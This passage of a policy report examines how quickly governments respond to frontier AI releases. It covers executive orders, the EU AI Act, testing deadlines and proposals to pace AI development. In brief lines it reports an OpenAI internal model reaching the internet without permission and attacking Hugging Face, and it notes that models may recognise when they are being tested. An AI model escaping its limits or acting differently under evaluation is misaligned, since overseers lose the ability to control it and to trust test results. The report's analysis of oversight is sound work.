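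But many authorities with suitable powers moved slowly, including most of the Garante's European counterparts in the ChatGPT case. The Garante itself took 703 days to fine OpenAI. Officials can also get results without using any power, as they did with GPT-5.6.

A single decision-maker does not guarantee speed. Biden's order needed nobody else's vote and still came 334 days after its trigger, while the nudification ban needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council and became law 207 days after its own. A single decision-maker can also block a response, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047 after both chambers had passed it.

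### Harm, deadlines, drafts and cooperation

The Trump administration's change of policy after Mythos Preview is the clearest evidence that a security threat makes governments respond faster. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* calls the June order a notable departure for an administration that had revoked Biden's order on its first day, and attributes the change to the new models. The June order came 56 days after Mythos Preview was announced, about a sixth of the time Biden took to issue his order after ChatGPT.

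A visible threat may not be enough to make governments respond quickly, though. After the attack on Hugging Face, the first binding demand with a known date came at least 34 days after OpenAI admitted its role, and Congress passed nothing. Governments can also act without waiting for evidence of harm, as Italy did when it blocked DeepSeek.

Deadlines worked when the people responsible for meeting them stood to lose something by missing them. Britain moved faster on its institute because of the Bletchley summit, and European legislators moved faster on the Omnibus because the high-risk rules were about to start. Trump's officials also met his 60-day limit for the review framework, one of several short deadlines in Executive Order 14409. But the European standards bodies lost little by missing their deadline, and legislators postponed the rules.

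An earlier text speeds up a response most when the new rule fits into it. The nudification ban needed only two additions to an existing list, and New York and Illinois could copy California's definitions. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act helped less. It had no place for general-purpose models, so legislators had to write a separate set of duties for them.

Cooperation from companies shortened disputes. ChatGPT was back in Italy after 29 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview began. OpenAI said it had accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But refusing to cooperate can bring a binding order sooner, as DeepSeek's refusal did in Italy.

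Cooperation may also help officials notice problems sooner. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government. It also agreed to join a clearinghouse that Trump's order had created for software vulnerabilities. The promise about jailbreaks is voluntary, and its value depends on which ones Anthropic considers significant.

### What slowed governments down

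Congress offers the strongest evidence that having many veto points, the stages at which someone can stop a bill, causes delay. Senators from both parties liked the idea of an AI regulator in May 2023, but none exists yet. Veto points matter most when opponents are willing to use them, however, and the Take It Down Act passed through the same stages in 335 days.

Lobbying often changed the content of a response more than its date. Technology leaders' objections delayed Executive Order 14409 by only 12 days, about a fifth of the total lag, but Trump signed a narrower version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Its shorter review period will affect every model under review. In California, though, opposition to SB 1047 delayed the response by a full year. Lobbying can also fail, as when the AI Act kept its duties for general-purpose models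 despite industry opposition, or help a bill, as when Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

Disputes over preemption have held up federal bills since 2025, and the administration has taken the same argument to court. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But preemption doesn't account for all of Congress's delay, because Congress had discussed frontier AI for 737 days before the House first voted to block state AI laws. The threat of preemption may also have led some states, including New York, to act faster.

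A change of government ended Biden's order and the unfinished reporting rule. Trump signed his own order on frontier models 498 days later, a longer gap than the time Biden's order had been in force. Yet the American testing institute survived, and Britain kept its own after electing a new government in July 2024. Both institutes relied on companies giving them access voluntarily, so a new government could change their priorities without repealing any duty on companies.

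Some delays begin before a government knows it has a decision to make. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article on AI-controlled robots and other physical systems, proposes measuring delays in reporting separately from the time an institution takes to respond. In the OpenAI incident, for example, a faster response by the attorney general could not have shortened the 56 days before the company announced its role.

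### Speed and durability

The fastest order against a frontier model lasted 18 days, and Biden's executive order lasted 448 days. The AI Act entered into force 610 days after ChatGPT's release and had been in force for 855 days by 4 December 2026. These three cases suggest that faster government responses don't last as long.

The other cases fit that pattern less well. Italy blocked DeepSeek in 10 days, and the ban was still in place more than a year later. China's measures took 258 days and remain in force after more than three years. The Garante's fine on OpenAI and Commerce's reporting rule both took longer, but a court annulled the fine and the rule never took effect.

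Whether a measure survives depends more on how easy it is to undo than on how long it took to make. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing the AI Act would take a new law, which legislators from several parties and countries would have to agree on. That protection is partial, because the Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 487 days before they began to apply.

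How long an order lasted is also a poor measure of its success if it was meant to end when a company changed something. The Garante's ChatGPT order and the Fable 5 controls both ended once the companies had made changes or commitments. But Biden meant his reporting requirement to continue, so its repeal cut off the information it was supposed to provide.

Governments can use a temporary order first and a statute later. Indonesia blocked Grok within 9 days of the first images, and the EU's permanent ban applied after 335 days. The two acted separately and dealt with different products, but their responses show that the same harm can justify both a temporary order and a statute.

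### Releases that drew no response

The sample is small, and most cases are in it because a government responded. No government is known to have passed a law or issued an order specifically because of Claude 3 in March 2024, GPT-4o in May 2024 or Gemini 3 in November 2025. Apart from routine tests and reviews, only two of OpenAI's 14 flagship models, ChatGPT and GPT-5.6 Sol, are known to have prompted a government measure aimed at their release. If a model with no response is counted as having an infinite lag, the median lag across all 14 is infinite. The medians above are much shorter because they show how long governments took when they acted.

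Many of those releases may not have needed a response. A regulator has little reason to act on a new model that is slightly better at programming if existing rules cover its risks. Anyone calling the missing responses failures would have to show what harm an earlier intervention could have prevented.

The choice of trigger also exaggerates how much faster governments have become. Seven of the 13 cases start with ChatGPT's release, even when the response was a state law written years later, mainly about dangers that newer models had made more plausible. The 2026 cases mostly start with a particular model or incident. For SB 53, the 265 days from introduction to signature measure California's legislative speed better than the 1,034 days from ChatGPT's release.

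## Can governance keep pace with releases months apart?

The US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 within three days of its release, but no frontier AI statute became law until at least 610 days after ChatGPT's release. Some observers expect the lag between releases and laws to grow. Others think some of the delay is useful, or that better-designed laws could shorten it. Many people at the AI companies want governments to be able to slow frontier AI development itself.

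### A gap that may widen

Faster legislatures would not close the whole gap, because evidence about AI also arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", which resembles the Collingridge dilemma.

Consultation takes time too. Ojanen and colleagues found that European experts wanted policies such as more citizen participation but thought them less likely to happen. The researchers describe a tension between the oversight people want and the difficulty of keeping up with the technology. The experts answered in mid-2024, before the fastest government responses.

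Neither work shows that the gap is growing. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

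OpenAI's figures give the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), three researchers at the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

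A government whose response time stayed the same would therefore fall further behind. At the earlier rate, OpenAI's loss would have fallen by about 0.059 during the 976 days before the EU's general-purpose duties applied. At the recent rate, the same fall takes about 138 days. Counting releases would miss most of this change, because the median interval between OpenAI's flagship releases shortened only from about 118 days to 75.

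The new rate may not last, however. LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the steep line reflects a one-time catch-up. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to rule that out.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining.

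Broader measures are mixed. Two capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer outputs. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August. Both findings can be true because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, so the acceleration may not be recent.

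A better objection to the forecast is that governments have also become faster. Trump's order on frontier models took about a sixth as long as Biden's, but it created only a voluntary review. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worried that policymakers' early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI. At its recent pace, OpenAI releases about five flagship models in a year.

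### The case for waiting

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He argues that a detailed law written then could have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would give lawmakers the evidence to write narrower rules.

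The EU's experience supports the argument. If legislators had quickly adopted the Commission's 2021 proposal, the AI Act would have had no rules for general-purpose models.

But waiting helps only if someone collects the evidence. OpenAI's models had been reaching the internet without permission for eight weeks before the company announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, and California's transparency law did not require a report. A government can also wait too long and then legislate in a hurry. IFP warns that if serious risks materialize, the public will demand action and politicians may respond with poorly reasoned measures. Its example is a proposed ban on AI data centers, which would slow AI research but also remove computing power that could help solve other problems.

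IFP's answer is to choose early measures that do little damage if the forecasts are wrong. It asks for policies that:

- target serious and irreversible harms;
- barely slow the spread of existing AI;
- are worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small;
- do not penalize cautious companies or countries;
- do not create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

More staff for government testing would meet these conditions fairly easily, but a licensing agency might fail the last one.

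By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency alone was no longer enough, because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the risks were real. He now wants testing to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that only its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But the proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own products, as it did two days after the essay appeared.

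Amodei says governments may one day need to treat AI like weapons material, but he still argues for waiting until the evidence supports harsher measures. That leaves open how much evidence would be enough. If policymakers don't decide this beforehand, they may have to argue about it again each time a new danger appears.

### Rules that change without a new law

A legislature can act before it knows the details if it lets an agency fill them in later. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes such a law. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually and might later add a threshold based on what models can do, since developers may learn to train dangerous models with less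 computation.

An annual review would still be slow compared with releases, and American administrative law could make it slower. Critiquing a rival proposal from OpenAI, Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that an agency normally has to go through notice and comment to change binding requirements. If a change took 13 months, the median the Cato Institute found for rulemaking, OpenAI would release about five flagship models before it took effect. Khan still defends the procedure because public comment makes it harder for companies to capture the regulator, and predictable rules let companies plan.

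Rules with a built-in trigger avoid some of this delay, because legislators decide in advance what happens once a model shows a certain ability. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. It would be much harder to agree on the test score that counts as sufficiently dangerous.

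Khan finds the same weakness in current proposals. Researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. A rule that depends on those measurements cannot bind anyone until they exist. Even apparently simple terms can take years to define. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

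A trigger also does nothing if nobody sees the event that should set it off. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* argues that a government may respond quickly to the robots it knows about and still be far behind if companies report only a few of them. Governments could likewise miss important events at the frontier if companies hide their internal use of models, or if models recognize when they are being tested.

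Sunset clauses are meant to keep rules from outliving their usefulness by making a law lapse unless the legislature renews it. Ojanen and colleagues mention them among the experimental tools for keeping regulation up to date. They suit emergency orders better than basic safety duties, because a divided Congress could let a useful law lapse by doing nothing. Anthropic's framework includes a narrow version, in which urgent restrictions on a model would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

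### When the tester misses its deadline

Mandatory testing before release would give officials information in time to use it, but the rules must also cover what happens if officials don't finish testing in time. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the US government's testing center. Congress would set a deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

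Suppose five frontier developers, Khan's rough count, each release a flagship every 75 days. CAISI would then receive a new model every 15 days. Suppose also that one team needs 30 days to evaluate a model and that the law sets a 30-day deadline.

With only one team, CAISI finishes evaluating the first model on day 30. The second model arrives on day 15, but its evaluation cannot start until day 30 and would end on day 60, 15 days after its deadline. If the team skips every second model, it can evaluate the rest on time. If it evaluates all of them in order, the queue grows and every evaluation after the first is late.

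As long as an evaluation takes no longer than the deadline allows, the share of models that CAISI can test on time is at most:

teams × days between new models ÷ days per evaluation

The result cannot exceed 100%. If an evaluation takes longer than the deadline, CAISI finishes none on time, however many teams it has.

| Teams | Days between new models | Days per evaluation | Largest share tested by a 30-day deadline |
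|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 30 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 | 35 | 0% |

The law is the same in every row, and only the tester's capacity, the pace of releases and the length of the tests change. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement by cutting CAISI's budget, without voting to repeal it. Companies could also weaken it by releasing models more often, although OpenAI's plan would exempt minor new versions.

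Real releases aren't evenly spaced. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had paused its riskiest cyber tests. Two teams could handle both models only if both teams were free. If AISI had been the tester under OpenAI's plan, the companies could have released both models without those tests once the deadline passed.

OpenAI's rule has a reasonable purpose. Without it, an understaffed agency could block a model indefinitely, and an administration could punish a company by never acting on its application. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. OpenAI also says the requirement should start only after CAISI has enough expertise and capacity.

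But CAISI could not block a release under this plan, even if it finished testing on time. The company would have to publish the findings and explain its response, and it could still face liability for severe harm. If CAISI missed the deadline, the company would have no completed findings to publish. Khan concludes that the requirement constrains companies least when CAISI is most overloaded.

Khan suggests either giving CAISI enough funding for the number of models it must test or allowing a limited extension when it runs late. An extension would help during a brief rush of releases but would not solve a permanent shortage of testing capacity. If CAISI had one team and a new model arrived every 15 days, a 15-day extension would still leave about half the models untested.

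Under one option in Anthropic's framework, if an independent evaluator lacked enough time or access, the agency could treat that as a violation by the developer and seek a fine or a ban on releasing further covered models. Developers would have a reason to hand over their models early. The evaluator could be a private organization, so one overloaded government office would not delay the whole industry. Companies might look for lenient evaluators, however, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in important cases.

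Anthropic's version is safer when testing is late, but it shifts the burden of delay to companies that may have done nothing wrong. Both versions need more qualified testers than now exist. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times the maximum Congress allowed its predecessor for 2024.

### Starting sooner or finishing faster

A government with limited time could try to pass a law sooner or put it into effect faster. In Kim's simulation of the EU's AI Act, passing the law sooner worked better, largely because cutting a year from the rollout moves its midpoint by only half a year. The difference nearly disappears in a fairer comparison.

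The "social burden" in the simulation is the area between Kim's two S-shaped curves while AI is ahead of the rules. For two complete S-curves of this kind, that area equals the distance between their midpoints, however steep each curve is:

burden ≈ midpoint of the rules − midpoint of the technology

Kim places the technology's midpoint one year after ChatGPT's release. The midpoint of the rules, which is the legislative lag plus half the rollout, comes at 2.67 years. The burden is the gap between the two midpoints, about 1.67 years.

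| Change | Midpoint moves earlier by | Cut in burden, by subtraction | Cut in burden, by Kim's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one year sooner | 1 year | 60% | 64.2% |
| Halve the rollout | Half a year | 30% | 30.3% |
| Start half a year sooner | Half a year | 30% | 32.7% |

The simple subtraction gives nearly the same results as the simulation. They differ slightly because Kim starts counting at ChatGPT's release and ignores any period when the rules are ahead. Kim did not report the last case, but it is the fairest comparison with a faster rollout because both move the midpoint by half a year. Both produce almost the same reduction.

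Two other assumptions in the simulation favor early action. The technology curve levels off, so the rules eventually catch up permanently, whereas a real frontier model may pose a danger that existing rules do not cover. A bad rule also counts as much as a good one, which leaves out the main drawback of acting too early.

Kim's practical lesson is to start with guidelines or other soft law instead of waiting for a perfect statute, and it does not depend on the exact percentages. The White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023 were such a start, but they imposed no legal duty. The simulation does not distinguish soft law from binding rules.

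### Pacing the Frontier

If governments cannot speed up enough, the remaining option is to slow AI development. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (The Irish Times, 2026). On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier".

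The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that the statement does not call for a slowdown now.

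The first 1,224 signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Most employees did not sign. An early count, using LinkedIn's employee numbers, found that 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The signatures show serious concern among people who know the technology well but do not measure the average view inside the companies.

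The text leaves out what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it, how long it would last and what companies should do in the meantime. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, called it "softpedaling" and objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language but thought the ambiguity had attracted more signatures.

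Both are probably right. The vague wording let rivals agree but gave lawmakers little to enact. A week later, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the letter and called for "clear, mandatory rules" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026), which the letter had not requested.

IFP tried to turn the request into policy with 23 recommendations:

| Area | Recommendations | Example |
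|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | A law on disclosing the risks of automated AI research |
| Government capacity | 3 | More money for CAISI |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI guidelines for rapid gains in capability |
| Verification | 6 | A data center whose use outsiders can fully verify |
| Resilience | 2 | Stronger defenses against cyber and biological attacks |
| US lead over rivals | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
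| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

In IFP's version of pacing, experts would identify which automated research is likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for it. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. IFP thinks AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

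That makes the proposal easier to accept than a general pause, but it would not necessarily help an overworked regulator, because a company that moved its computing power from research to products might release more products. The benefit would be fewer sudden jumps in capability, which leave testers and lawmakers the least time to respond.

### Competition and verification

The main obstacle to slowing down is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. Everyone may be safer if all companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone can lose customers and its technical lead to a less careful rival. The same applies to countries, and American policymakers worry most about China. The money at stake adds to the pressure. In July, about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, according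 to Axios.

Companies can slow down briefly on their own. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and twice paused some of its work after security problems. These pauses lasted days or weeks and dealt with problems inside one company, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for many months while its rivals continued.

The statement's supporters can reply that they are asking for help because voluntary restraint is unreliable. A joint slowdown can last only if each participant knows that the others are complying. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that some experts favor an arrangement like nuclear arms control, with limits on both sides and ways to check them.

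Governments do not yet have the tools for those checks. IFP makes six recommendations on verification, including test sites for monitoring hardware, research programs and prizes. Most of the six would have to succeed before a treaty could rely on them. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation, which would matter if China refused inspections.

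Seven of IFP's proposals aim to extend the American lead, on the theory that a larger lead gives the country more time to manage risks. But the United States would have to use some of that lead to slow down, and tighter chip controls could make China less willing to cooperate.

In November, Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss as a shared measure. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In response, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures.

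A loss limit would have advantages over the computing thresholds in existing laws. More efficient training methods let a company build a stronger model with the same computation, and loss reflects that improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who, for this reason, thought loss much better than computation alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure. Companies can also calculate loss before a release, so a limit could cover internal models like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

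Companies could get around such a limit, though. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that companies might rely more on reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's abilities without lowering its pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning also has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also spend the waiting period finding better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

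A loss limit would also be hard to verify. OpenAI measured its models on its private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or compare the result directly with a rival's. Regulators would need access to unreleased models and a common test set of text that no company had used for training.
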